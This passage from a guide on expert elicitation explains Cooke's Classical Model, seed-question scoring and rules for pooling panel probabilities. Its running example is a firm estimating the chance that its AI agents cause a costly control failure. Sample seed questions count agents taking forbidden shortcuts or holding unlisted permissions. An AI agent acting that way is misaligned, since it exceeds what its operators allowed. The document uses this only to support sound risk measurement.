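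For each quantity, experts gave three numbers that they believed the true value had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers are called quantiles. The experts also answered 16 seed questions about glaciology in the same format. Kurowicka and colleagues count 22 experts, while Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, count 20 in their database.

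Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, reported that a rise of more than two metres by 2100 was within the 90% range for high emissions. Nobody can check that range for decades, so the organisers, much like the owner of a risk register, could test the experts directly only with the seed questions.

### Scoring an expert on ten seed questions

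An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how closely the actual shares match these percentages.

T = 2N × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions. For each interval, s is the share of true answers that fell in it, and p is the share that should have. An interval with no true answers adds nothing to T. T is zero when s and p match in every interval, and it grows as the match gets worse. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which analysts find using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

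Suppose there are ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers fall in the four intervals, in order. Then T is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111), or 1.50, and the score is 0.68.

| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the expert's 90% range | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
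| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten questions, because the number of answers in each interval must be a whole number. The expert in the third row, whose ranges contained every answer, scores slightly lower than the one in the second row, because 90% ranges should miss occasionally. The expert in the last row was severely overconfident, with a score less than 1/100,000 of the second-row expert's.

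An expert could score well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the second score, information, rewards experts who concentrate their probability in narrower ranges.

Information on one question = the sum, over the four intervals, of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the question's whole range that the interval covers. The whole range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true answer, if that is more extreme), plus 10% at each end. If the quantity is a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 then scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the distance between the outer answers roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on where the middle answer falls. In an example from Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, answers of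 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

The analyst averages the information scores over the seed questions and multiplies the two scores.

Weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α

Weight = 0, if statistical accuracy is below α

The cut-off, α, has a large effect on the weights. Suppose Ana's result is in the second row of the table and her information score is 0.55. Ben's is in the fourth row and Cat's in the fifth, and both have information scores of 1.15. With no cut-off, Ana gets 76% of the weight, Ben gets 24% and Cat gets about 0.001%. With any cut-off between 0.11 and 0.68, Ana gets all of it.

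To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's score as the cut-off, combines the distributions of the experts who pass, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off that gives the best combined score, and the resulting weights are called "optimised". A common variant recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range for one question has less influence on that question.

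Everyone agrees to this procedure before seeing the results, so it meets the first section's condition that the analyst choose the pooling rule in advance. It also tests the experts in a way that an outsider can check.

### Evidence from new questions

A proper test of performance weights uses questions that played no part in setting them, because weights usually look good on the seed questions they were fitted to. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one when tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

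Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and checked the prediction for the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen 21% of the time, so Clemen found no significant advantage. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same approach to a set of 28 studies and found a significant advantage overall, but the advantage was not significant when they expanded the set to 40.

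Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have performed equally well and should get equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining results favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, which is then tested on the removed tail. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so the combined forecast is again tested on the result it now underestimates.

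The objection is sound, but the coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than the Classical Model, so it can't show how large the bias was in Clemen's test.

Colson and Cooke avoided most of the problem by removing more questions. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten seed questions there are 45 splits. Performance weights got a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their statistical accuracy was about three-quarters that of equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high.

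Cooke and colleagues later extended the database to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies, and their combined score was 1.63 times as high on average. The mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

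The advantage also depends heavily on who is on the panel. The ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but 1.2 otherwise. If nobody on a panel judges uncertainty well, changing the weights can't improve the result much.

A good result on the seed questions doesn't guarantee a good result on other questions. In a study that Colson and Cooke label "San Diego", performance weights beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, with combined scores of 0.61 and 0.36. But when the seed questions were split, with some used to set the weights and the rest to test them, performance weights did worse than equal weights for every size of split. An analyst should run this test on the firm's own panel before relying on the weights.

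### Scrambled panels

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts with high scores were just lucky, or less tired than the others that day. For a panel of 15, they created 15 artificial experts by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to each seed question. If the apparent differences in skill are only noise, an artificial panel should look much like the real one.

They made 1,000 scrambled panels for each study. If the noise explanation were right, the real panel would have higher average statistical accuracy than 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did in 20. Scrambling reproduced the very bad scores even less often than the very good ones, because it spreads a consistently overconfident expert's answers across the panel.

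This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at judging uncertainty, at least across one set of similar questions. However, the researchers calculated that the differences could be pure noise in about a fifth of the studies, in which case performance weights would favor experts who were merely lucky.

The test used only seed questions, often from one session, so it can't show whether the skill carries over to the question the panel was convened to answer. A glaciologist who is good at judging measurements from the past decade may not be good at judging conditions in 2300.

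### Which errors the scores reward

Most of these comparisons use the combined score, which favours the Classical Model because the method is designed to maximise it. Someone who cared only about statistical accuracy would choose equal weights, given the scores of 0.43 and 0.54.

A register owner has some reason to take that view, because the main advantage of performance weights is a narrower range, which helps only if it still contains the truth. A firm deciding how much cash to keep for an AI control failure might lose some interest if the range is too wide, but it might go bankrupt if the range is too narrow.

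Other measures also favour performance weights, but less clearly. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions on new questions. The predictions came from repeated splits of only 62 studies, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of weighting the experts' full distributions equally. The error under equal weighting was therefore only about 1.13 times that under performance weighting, and most of the gain over averaging medians came from asking experts for a whole range.

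Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, combined the Classical Model with the IDEA protocol. They applied several sets of weights to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts described earlier. Performance weights improved some of the groups' judgments, but the researchers warn that improvement isn't guaranteed. They think seed questions are useful mainly because they let an analyst check whichever combination the panel uses, including one with equal weights.

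The scoring rule can also give a very accurate expert a low score. Hemming and colleagues describe an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions. The rule counts an exact hit as falling in the second interval, so the four intervals contain 1, 9, 0 and 0 of the true answers, and the expert's statistical accuracy is only about 0.003. So many exact hits are very unlikely with continuous quantities, but less so with small counts, which a firm might well use.

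### Few seeds and one dominant expert

Most studies use around ten seed questions, so a single answer can change a score a lot. In the reef study, the highest possible statistical accuracy was 0.93, and the best anyone achieved was 0.53. The difference came from one more true value falling outside the expert's range.

Hanea and Nane advise analysts not to read much into such gaps. They treat scores of 0.83 and 0.39 as equally good, and reserve the label "poorly calibrated" for scores below about 0.05. But under the weighting formula, an expert who scores 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of an expert who scores 0.39, if their information scores are equal.

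The cut-off can magnify a small difference further. In 14 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke tabulate, the optimised combination has exactly the same scores as the best single expert, which implies that one person got all the weight. Who gets the weight can depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst uses. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 13 of the 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose those 13. Eight of the 20 experts got some weight in at least one version, and for seven of these eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% across versions.

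Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests validate the method, not any particular set of weights. A board will probably find this unsatisfying, because it will see only one set. If an auditor asks why the firm's likelihood is 1% when four of its five experts said 3% or more, it would be a poor answer to say that the experts were weighted by their answers to three questions about last year's logs.

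Defenders point out that an expert with zero weight can still contribute. All the experts help set the range over which the analyst defines everyone's distributions, and their answers help show whether the result depends on one person. In an ice-sheet study published in 2013, two experts got all the weight. Hanea and Nane report that removing either of them barely changed the combination's statistical accuracy, but that removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3. This is a fair reply to the charge that the organisers wasted people's time, but it doesn't make the result depend on more people's opinions.

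### When the seed questions are related

The formula for statistical accuracy assumes that the seed questions are independent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (October 2026), Calleo shows what happens when they aren't. In one published panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If violence rises unexpectedly around the world, an expert gets many of these questions wrong at once. The formula counts these as separate errors, although they all come from failing to foresee the same global rise.

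In Calleo's simulations, about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should have had a standard score below 0.05. The actual share was 25% with 20 strongly related seed questions and 68% with 100, because adding questions increased the apparent evidence much faster than the real evidence. The 21 questions on political violence provided only about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. After Calleo corrected for this, all 15 experts still scored badly, although the original method had given one of them 98% of the weight.

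Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, any number of them is equivalent to at most 3.68/ρ independent questions. That limit is about 15 for a correlation of 0.25 and about 7 for a correlation of 0.5.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and measured how well the combinations predicted new quantities. The table shows their error relative to that of equal weights, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

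| Simulated panel | Relation between seeds | Optimised weights | Weights with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts miscalibrated | none | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Half the experts miscalibrated | strong | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Two of eight miscalibrated | none | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Two of eight miscalibrated | strong | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 16% to 19%. Optimised weights gained little or nothing, even when the seed questions were unrelated. They put nearly all the weight on one or two people, and so lost most of the benefit of averaging. Correcting the experts' scores for related questions made those scores fairer but did not improve the predictions.

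These experts are simulated and Calleo chose their flaws, so the percentages may not apply to a real panel. There is some support from real data, though. When Cooke and colleagues compared the errors in medians, weights without a cut-off did about as well as the best optimised ones, and which came first depended on how they treated very large errors. Dropping the cut-off seems safer for a company, because someone like Cat still gets almost no weight, but Ben isn't excluded over one or two unlucky answers.

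### Seed questions for AI control failures

It is unclear whether anyone has used the Classical Model for AI risk. The applications that Cooke and colleagues highlight include nuclear safety, air pollution, food poisoning and volcanoes, but not AI. None of the AI panels described earlier weighted its members by their answers to seed questions. A firm that tries the model should therefore treat the first year as a trial.

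Seed questions should come from the same field as the main question and require the same kind of thinking. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the near future, because nobody can look up the answers. Past events can also work if the records are unpublished, and questions about the past from a neighbouring field are a last resort. For a company with AI agents, good sources are incident counts from its own logs, results of evaluations due within a few months, and audit findings. These could produce seed questions such as the following.

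1. "How many actions by the firm's AI agents will its permission system block between 1 January and 31 March 2027, according to the security log on 7 April?"
2. "In March 2027, an outside tester will give the firm's agents 400 tasks, each with a shortcut that the instructions forbid. In how many tasks will an agent take the shortcut?"
3. "An audit due on 30 April 2027 will check the access rights of 150 agents. How many of them will have at least one permission that is missing from the firm's written list?"

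Each expert would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The numbers of tasks and agents are deliberately large because if the answer is likely to be 0, 1 or 2, an expert can't give three sensible quantiles, and answers that exactly equal a quantile become common enough to distort the score.

The analyst should give every expert the same basic facts, such as how many agents the firm runs and how many actions the system blocked last quarter. Otherwise the first question would mainly test who has access to the log. An outside expert who knows little about the firm can still score well on statistical accuracy by giving wide ranges, and will score lower only on information.

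Some experts can change the answers to the questions used to test them. The manager responsible for the agents could remove their unnecessary permissions the week before the audit, which would improve security but make the question a poor test of the manager's judgment. The firm should either keep such people off the panel or leave out the questions they can influence.

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions when the panel has up to 35 main questions and a full day. Fifteen versions of the first question, one for each department, would be nearly useless, because every count could jump together if the firm switched all its agents to a new model in February. A better set would mix logs, tests and audits, involve several models and suppliers, and include some questions about ordinary IT failures. The analyst could also record what each question has in common with the others, as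 Calleo suggests, and state roughly how many independent questions the set is equivalent to.

Writing good questions takes expertise too. Hanea and Nane suggest that two specialists help draft them, but those two can't then join the panel. A firm with only six people who understand its agents could be left with four for the panel. The firm also needs an analyst comfortable with the statistics, and Cooke and colleagues think finding one is the hardest part.

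Seed questions about early 2027 can't be scored in time to weight the experts for a register that the board approves in January. The firm could start with seed questions drawn from its unpublished 2026 logs, or it could enter an equally weighted estimate in January and revise it in May, as long as it writes down the weighting rule before the answers are known.

### From quantities to a yes-or-no event

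The running example, whether an AI agent will cause a $10 million failure in 2027, has a yes-or-no answer, so an expert can't give quantiles for it. Cooke's original method included a version for probabilities, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it, that the standard software doesn't support it, and that it needs many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question, so analysts shouldn't use scores on the three seed questions above directly as weights for a set of yes-or-no questions.

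An analyst could give the experts yes-or-no seed questions and use the Brier score instead. Cooke objects that an expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total Brier score whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times, although the second result shows that the expert is badly wrong about the coin. The objection matters less when the aim is to compare experts, since one who said 90% would score far better after 100 heads. The bigger obstacle is that telling a 1% forecaster from a 3% forecaster takes about 250 questions, as the first section showed.

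A more practical solution is to turn the event into a quantity. Cooke and colleagues describe elicitation as asking for the result of an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. The analyst could ask, "Imagine 1,000 firms with the same agents, permissions and safeguards as ours. In how many would this failure happen in 2027?" This question has the same format as the ones about 400 tasks and 150 agents.

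Suppose an expert answers 2, 10 and 60. The probability for one firm is the average number of failures divided by 1,000, and the average is not the median. The Classical Model spreads the probability evenly within each interval. If the whole range runs from 0 to 66, the average is

0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.45 × 35 + 0.05 × 63 = 21.65

The probability is therefore about 2.2%, although the expert's median estimate was 10 firms in 1,000, or 1%. In the earlier example, the monitoring tool is worth buying above 2%, so an analyst who copied the median into the register would wrongly decide not to buy it. The 2.2% depends on assuming an even spread, especially between 10 and 60 firms, so the analyst should show the expert this figure and ask whether it seems right.

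Because the 1,000 firms in the question share the same agents, a single flaw in a model could cause failures at hundreds of them at once. Experts need to include that possibility in their upper estimate, and some will forget. They could instead estimate each step separately, as SaferAI does: how many unauthorised actions the agents take, how many of those last more than 24 hours, and how many of those cost over $10 million. Seed questions can test experts' estimates well for the first step, a little for the second and hardly at all for the third.

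### Ordinary questions and extreme events

Performance weighting relies on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the main question. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts gave quantiles for single quantities and also judged how strongly pairs of quantities were related. The experts who were better at the first task tended to be worse at the second.

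Blocked actions happen every day, so an expert can estimate next quarter's number from last quarter's. A $10 million control failure requires several safeguards to fail together, perhaps because the agents have gained an ability they didn't have last quarter. As in the 2022 tournament, good scores on short-run questions may be weak evidence of how well a person judges rare disasters.

Asking for more extreme quantiles wouldn't solve this. If the analyst asked experts for a value that the answer to each seed question has a 1% chance of exceeding, it would still take hundreds of questions to tell an accurate expert from one whose values actually have a 3% chance of being exceeded.

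Seed questions can still identify experts who are far too confident, and there are many of them. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' database had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Someone whose 90% ranges miss four answers out of ten is probably also too confident when calling a control failure almost impossible or almost certain. If two experts both pass the test but one says 1% and the other 3%, the firm will have to compare their reasons.

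## Combining a panel's answers, and the case for recording a range

Experts often still disagree after comparing their reasons, but the firm has to enter a likelihood in the register. Suppose five experts have studied and discussed the running example, a $10 million control failure at the firm in 2027, and their final answers are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. Each has passed a basic test of judgment, and the firm has no good reason to give any of them more weight than the others. It needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines the five answers into one.

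### Five rules and three scores

Some of the rules use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 0.111.

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Trimmed mean = the arithmetic mean after dropping the lowest and highest answers

Median = the middle answer

Geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

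Extremised odds = (geometric mean of odds)^a, with a above 1

The last two rules produce odds, which the analyst converts back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Extremising a forecast means pushing it away from the middle of the scale, and the exponent a sets how far. The table sets a to 1.5 and applies the British register's scores to the firm's one-year entry.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | British score | Expected loss |
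|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 43.5 / 5 | 8.7% | 4 | $870,000 |
| Trimmed mean | (1 + 2 + 10) / 3 | 4.3% | 3 | $433,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds of 0.0346 | 3.3% | 3 | $334,000 |
| Median | middle of five | 2% | 3 | $200,000 |
| Extremised odds | 0.0346^1.5 = 0.0064 | 0.6% | 2 | $64,000 |

The same five answers can therefore score 2, 3 or 4, depending on the rule. At $200,000 a year, the monitoring tool is worth buying under the first three rules, breaks even under the median, and is not worth buying under the extremised figure. So the firm has to choose the rule before it sees the answers.

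### What each rule does with a lone estimate

The rules differ most in how they treat the most extreme estimates. In the next table, either the most worried expert's estimate rises from 30% to 60%, or the least worried expert's falls from 0.5% to 0.005%.

| Rule | Original panel | Highest answer becomes 60% | Lowest answer becomes 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 14.7% | 8.6% |
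| Trimmed mean | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Extremised odds | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The arithmetic mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, as it did for the MIT panel, so the 30% answer alone contributes 6 of the 8.7 percentage points. That weighting is reasonable if the fourth and fifth experts know something the others don't, but the mean is misleading if the fifth misread the question.

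The median and the trimmed mean protect the firm against misreadings, but they would also discount the answer of the one engineer who knows that an access control is broken. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, note that the median does worse than the mean when the outliers lie in the direction of the truth. The trimmed mean also requires somebody to decide how much to trim. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found no principled way to choose the amount in advance for a single set of forecasts. On this panel, their default of trimming 10% would amount to removing half an answer from each end.

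The geometric mean of odds makes sense if experts have much the same evidence and err by a factor rather than by a number of percentage points. Suppose two experts should both say 1%, but one says 0.1% and the other says 10%. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains more generally that random error near either end of the probability scale pushes the arithmetic mean towards the middle, because answers can't go below 0 or above 100%.

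Geometric pooling, however, gives very low answers a lot of influence. If one expert says zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the other four think. Analysts usually replace zeros to avoid this, and Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of exactly 0% with 1%. That may do little harm when forecasting elections, but on this panel it would give the expert who calls a failure impossible a higher probability than the one who says 0.5%.

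### Two properties that pull in opposite directions

Some statisticians prefer the geometric pool because it is externally Bayesian, meaning the result is the same whether the experts take in new evidence before or after the analyst pools their answers. Suppose another company that runs the same agents reports a serious incident. All five experts agree that this news is twice as likely if their own firm is heading for a failure as if it isn't, so each doubles their odds.

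| Rule | Experts update, then analyst pools | Analyst pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Median | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| Extremised odds | 1.8% | 1.3% |

This helps a firm that revises its register often, because a risk manager can update the pooled figure without calling the panel back.

The arithmetic mean's advantage is that its results add up. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a forecasting forum, gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. It also gives 67.5% to "the first or the second", although the two separately add up to 65%. If a firm splits its control failures by cause, the pooled probabilities of the causes will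 always sum to the pooled total with the arithmetic mean, but not with the geometric mean of odds.

### Why averages of good forecasts are too timid

Suppose two engineers both start from a 1% failure rate. Each studies 100 past deployments, finds three failures and raises the estimate to 2%. If they studied different deployments, someone who had seen all 200 would be more confident than either engineer that the rate is above 1%. Under a simple model from *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), the combined estimate should be 2.3% if the starting estimate counts as much as 100 observations. Averaging the two engineers' estimates gives only 2%, because it counts their shared starting estimate twice.

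This is why the average of well-calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident, and why forecasters extremise it. But in this example the estimate should move up, away from the engineers' initial 1%. The usual formula, with an exponent of 1.5, would lower their 2% to 0.3%.

The usual formula goes wrong here because it treats 50% as the starting point. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. An analyst can build this into the rule by working in log odds, with b as the base rate and m as the panel's mean.

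Pooled log odds = b + 1.5 × (m − b)

For the panel of five, the result depends almost entirely on b.

| Assumed base rate | Extremised result | British score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 3 |
| 1% | 6.0% | 4 |

Because the base rate for AI control failures is unknown, nobody knows whether to adjust this panel's answer up or down. Hanea and colleagues call moving an answer away from the base rate fascinating in theory, but they used the simpler method because the base rate is usually unknown.

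How far to push is just as unsettled. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another forum post, objects that the exponent gives the analyst an extra number to choose. With exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2, this panel's result is 3.3%, 0.6% and 0.1%, which score 3, 2 and 1 respectively. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) supports a small push by proving that, in its model, moving a pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it. But that result is about many questions taken together, and a register entry is only one question.

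Extremising also assumes that the experts know different things. If the two engineers had studied the same 100 deployments, 2% would be the right answer and extremising it would be a mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can even justify moving the average back towards the base rate. Panel members who have read the same briefing and discussed it for an afternoon share a great deal of information.

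Shared evidence can also distort plain averages. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, propose grouping experts by their reasons and treating their answers as data for a statistical model, so that a large group with one idea doesn't dominate. In a crude version, if the three experts with the lowest estimates all rely on the same reassuring security test, the analyst can average their estimates first and count the result as one answer. The arithmetic mean then rises from 8.7% to 13.7%.

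### The IARPA tournament

The best-known test of pooling rules on real forecasts is the IARPA tournament, the US intelligence contest in which Hanea's team tried the IDEA protocol. From 2011 to 2015, five university teams competed to collect and combine probabilities on hundreds of political, economic and military questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership in the next four months. Most of the questions resolved within a year.

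The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned some to work alone and others in teams, trained some of each group in probability, and brought together the most accurate 2% each year as superforecasters. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best algorithms assigned more than 50% probability to the correct outcome in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

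In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremising formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 events from more than 1,300 people. It beat several standard rules for combining forecasts.

The later study by Satopää and colleagues helps explain why. They used yes-or-no questions that had been open for up to 180 days and measured how much of each rule's gain came from less random noise, less bias and better use of information. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the answer was known, the arithmetic mean improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but the mean also drifted towards 50% and diluted the better-informed people's knowledge, which worsened it by 0.02. Averaging on a stretched scale much like log odds avoided nearly all of that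 loss.

The researchers then tested three refinements, each time predicting a question they had left out when tuning the rule. They favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had updated often, and recalibrated the pooled figure by shifting or stretching it. The first two mostly reduced noise, while recalibration produced nearly all the reduction in bias. Recalibration alone did about as well as all three together. For superforecasters, a simple average was hard to beat except shortly before a question resolved, apparently because they had already found most of the public information and their forecasts differed mainly because of noise.

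The tournament is good evidence for pooling, and reasonable evidence for extremising when many strangers forecast ordinary events. It is much weaker evidence for extremising a 3% risk, partly because it used Brier scores. Suppose the true probability is the panel's geometric 3.3% and the analyst extremises it to 0.6%. The expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0007, about a seventieth of the gain from averaging in the tournament. But the firm's estimate of its expected loss falls from $334,000 to $64,000, enough to reverse its purchase decision. An exponent tuned on Brier scores mainly reflects forecasts nearer the middle of the scale, where mistakes affect the score more.

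Weights based on past accuracy have the same weakness. Satopää and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average Brier score. If the five experts had given these probabilities to twenty earlier rare events, none of which happened, the expert who said 0.5% would score 0.99998 and the one who said 30% would score 0.91. Using those scores as weights would lower the arithmetic mean from 8.7% to 8.3%. Cooke's seed questions about quantities separate experts much more sharply, though they test a different skill.

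An extremising rule borrowed from another field can badly distort a panel's estimate. Hanea and colleagues extremised forecasts of whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They chose how far to push the forecasts towards 0% or 100% to suit those questions, whose answers they already knew. The same formula would turn this panel's 8.7% into 0.004%, or about 1 in 25,000, which is far from what anyone on the panel believes.

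The register entry covers a year, but the longest horizon Satopää and colleagues plotted was about 60 days. Recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made many weeks ahead, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

### Averaging ranges

Experts who answer the question about 1,000 similar firms give a range as well as a middle value. Cooke and colleagues call it a common and rather severe mistake to combine these ranges by averaging the low ends and then the high ends. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains no value that either considers likely.

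The alternative is to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. The resulting distribution runs from roughly 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends. Its variance, a standard measure of spread, has two parts.

Variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

In this example, the disagreement between the experts adds 25 to the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the ends of the ranges leaves out this disagreement. If the second expert's range were 1,000 to 1,001, the averaged range would still be one unit wide.

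*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) checked both methods against seed questions from 49 studies. At the 5% level, a statistical test rejected the averaged ranges as inaccurate in 28 studies, but the averaged probabilities in only two.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler had defended averaging quantiles in their 2013 paper *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They showed that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. This can be an advantage because averaged probabilities are often too spread out. On professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, averaged quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng treat the choice of method as dependent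 on the data.

The two results can be reconciled by considering how much the experts' ranges overlap. Economists who forecast next year's inflation watch the same figures, and their ranges presumably overlap a good deal, so a narrower forecast in the middle is often sensible. AI experts' ranges may not overlap at all. If one expects a failure at 1 to 5 firms in 1,000 and another at 100 to 300, averaging the ends gives about 50 to 150, a moderate range that neither expert holds. The pooled likelihood is unaffected, because both methods give the same mean, but a board reading the range would think that the experts roughly agreed.

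Cooke does allow one use for averaged quantiles, filling a gap between two known cases. If an expert has given ranges for fleets of 1,000 and 3,000 agents, averaging the two ranges is a reasonable way to estimate the range for 2,000.

Averaging only the experts' medians can also mislead when the quantity has no natural upper limit. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make enormous errors so often that an average may not stabilise even as the panel grows. This matters for estimates of costs or of the number of unauthorised actions. The problem is milder for probabilities because they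 can't exceed 100%.

### Should a split panel have one number?

Three experts on the panel think a failure is unlikely to affect the firm and one thinks it could easily happen, but none of them believes the probability is 8.7% or 3.3%. A critic can say that any single figure hides the most important thing the firm has learned, that informed people disagree by a factor of 60.

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, goes further in his brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), arguing that probability is often the wrong tool. He distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die comes up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. Probability works well for randomness, but Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk.

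Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides have no star, so the probability is at most 4/6, which is the Plausibility. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The same idea works for an expert's view of a failure, which needs three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the failure will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

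Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The panel gave only probabilities, so the analyst has to assume how much the experts know. For illustration, Lohn assumes the experts are 30% reliable. The expert who said 30% then has C = 0.09, N = 0.21 and I = 0.70, and the one who said 0.5% has C = 0.0015, N = 0.2985 and I = 0.70.

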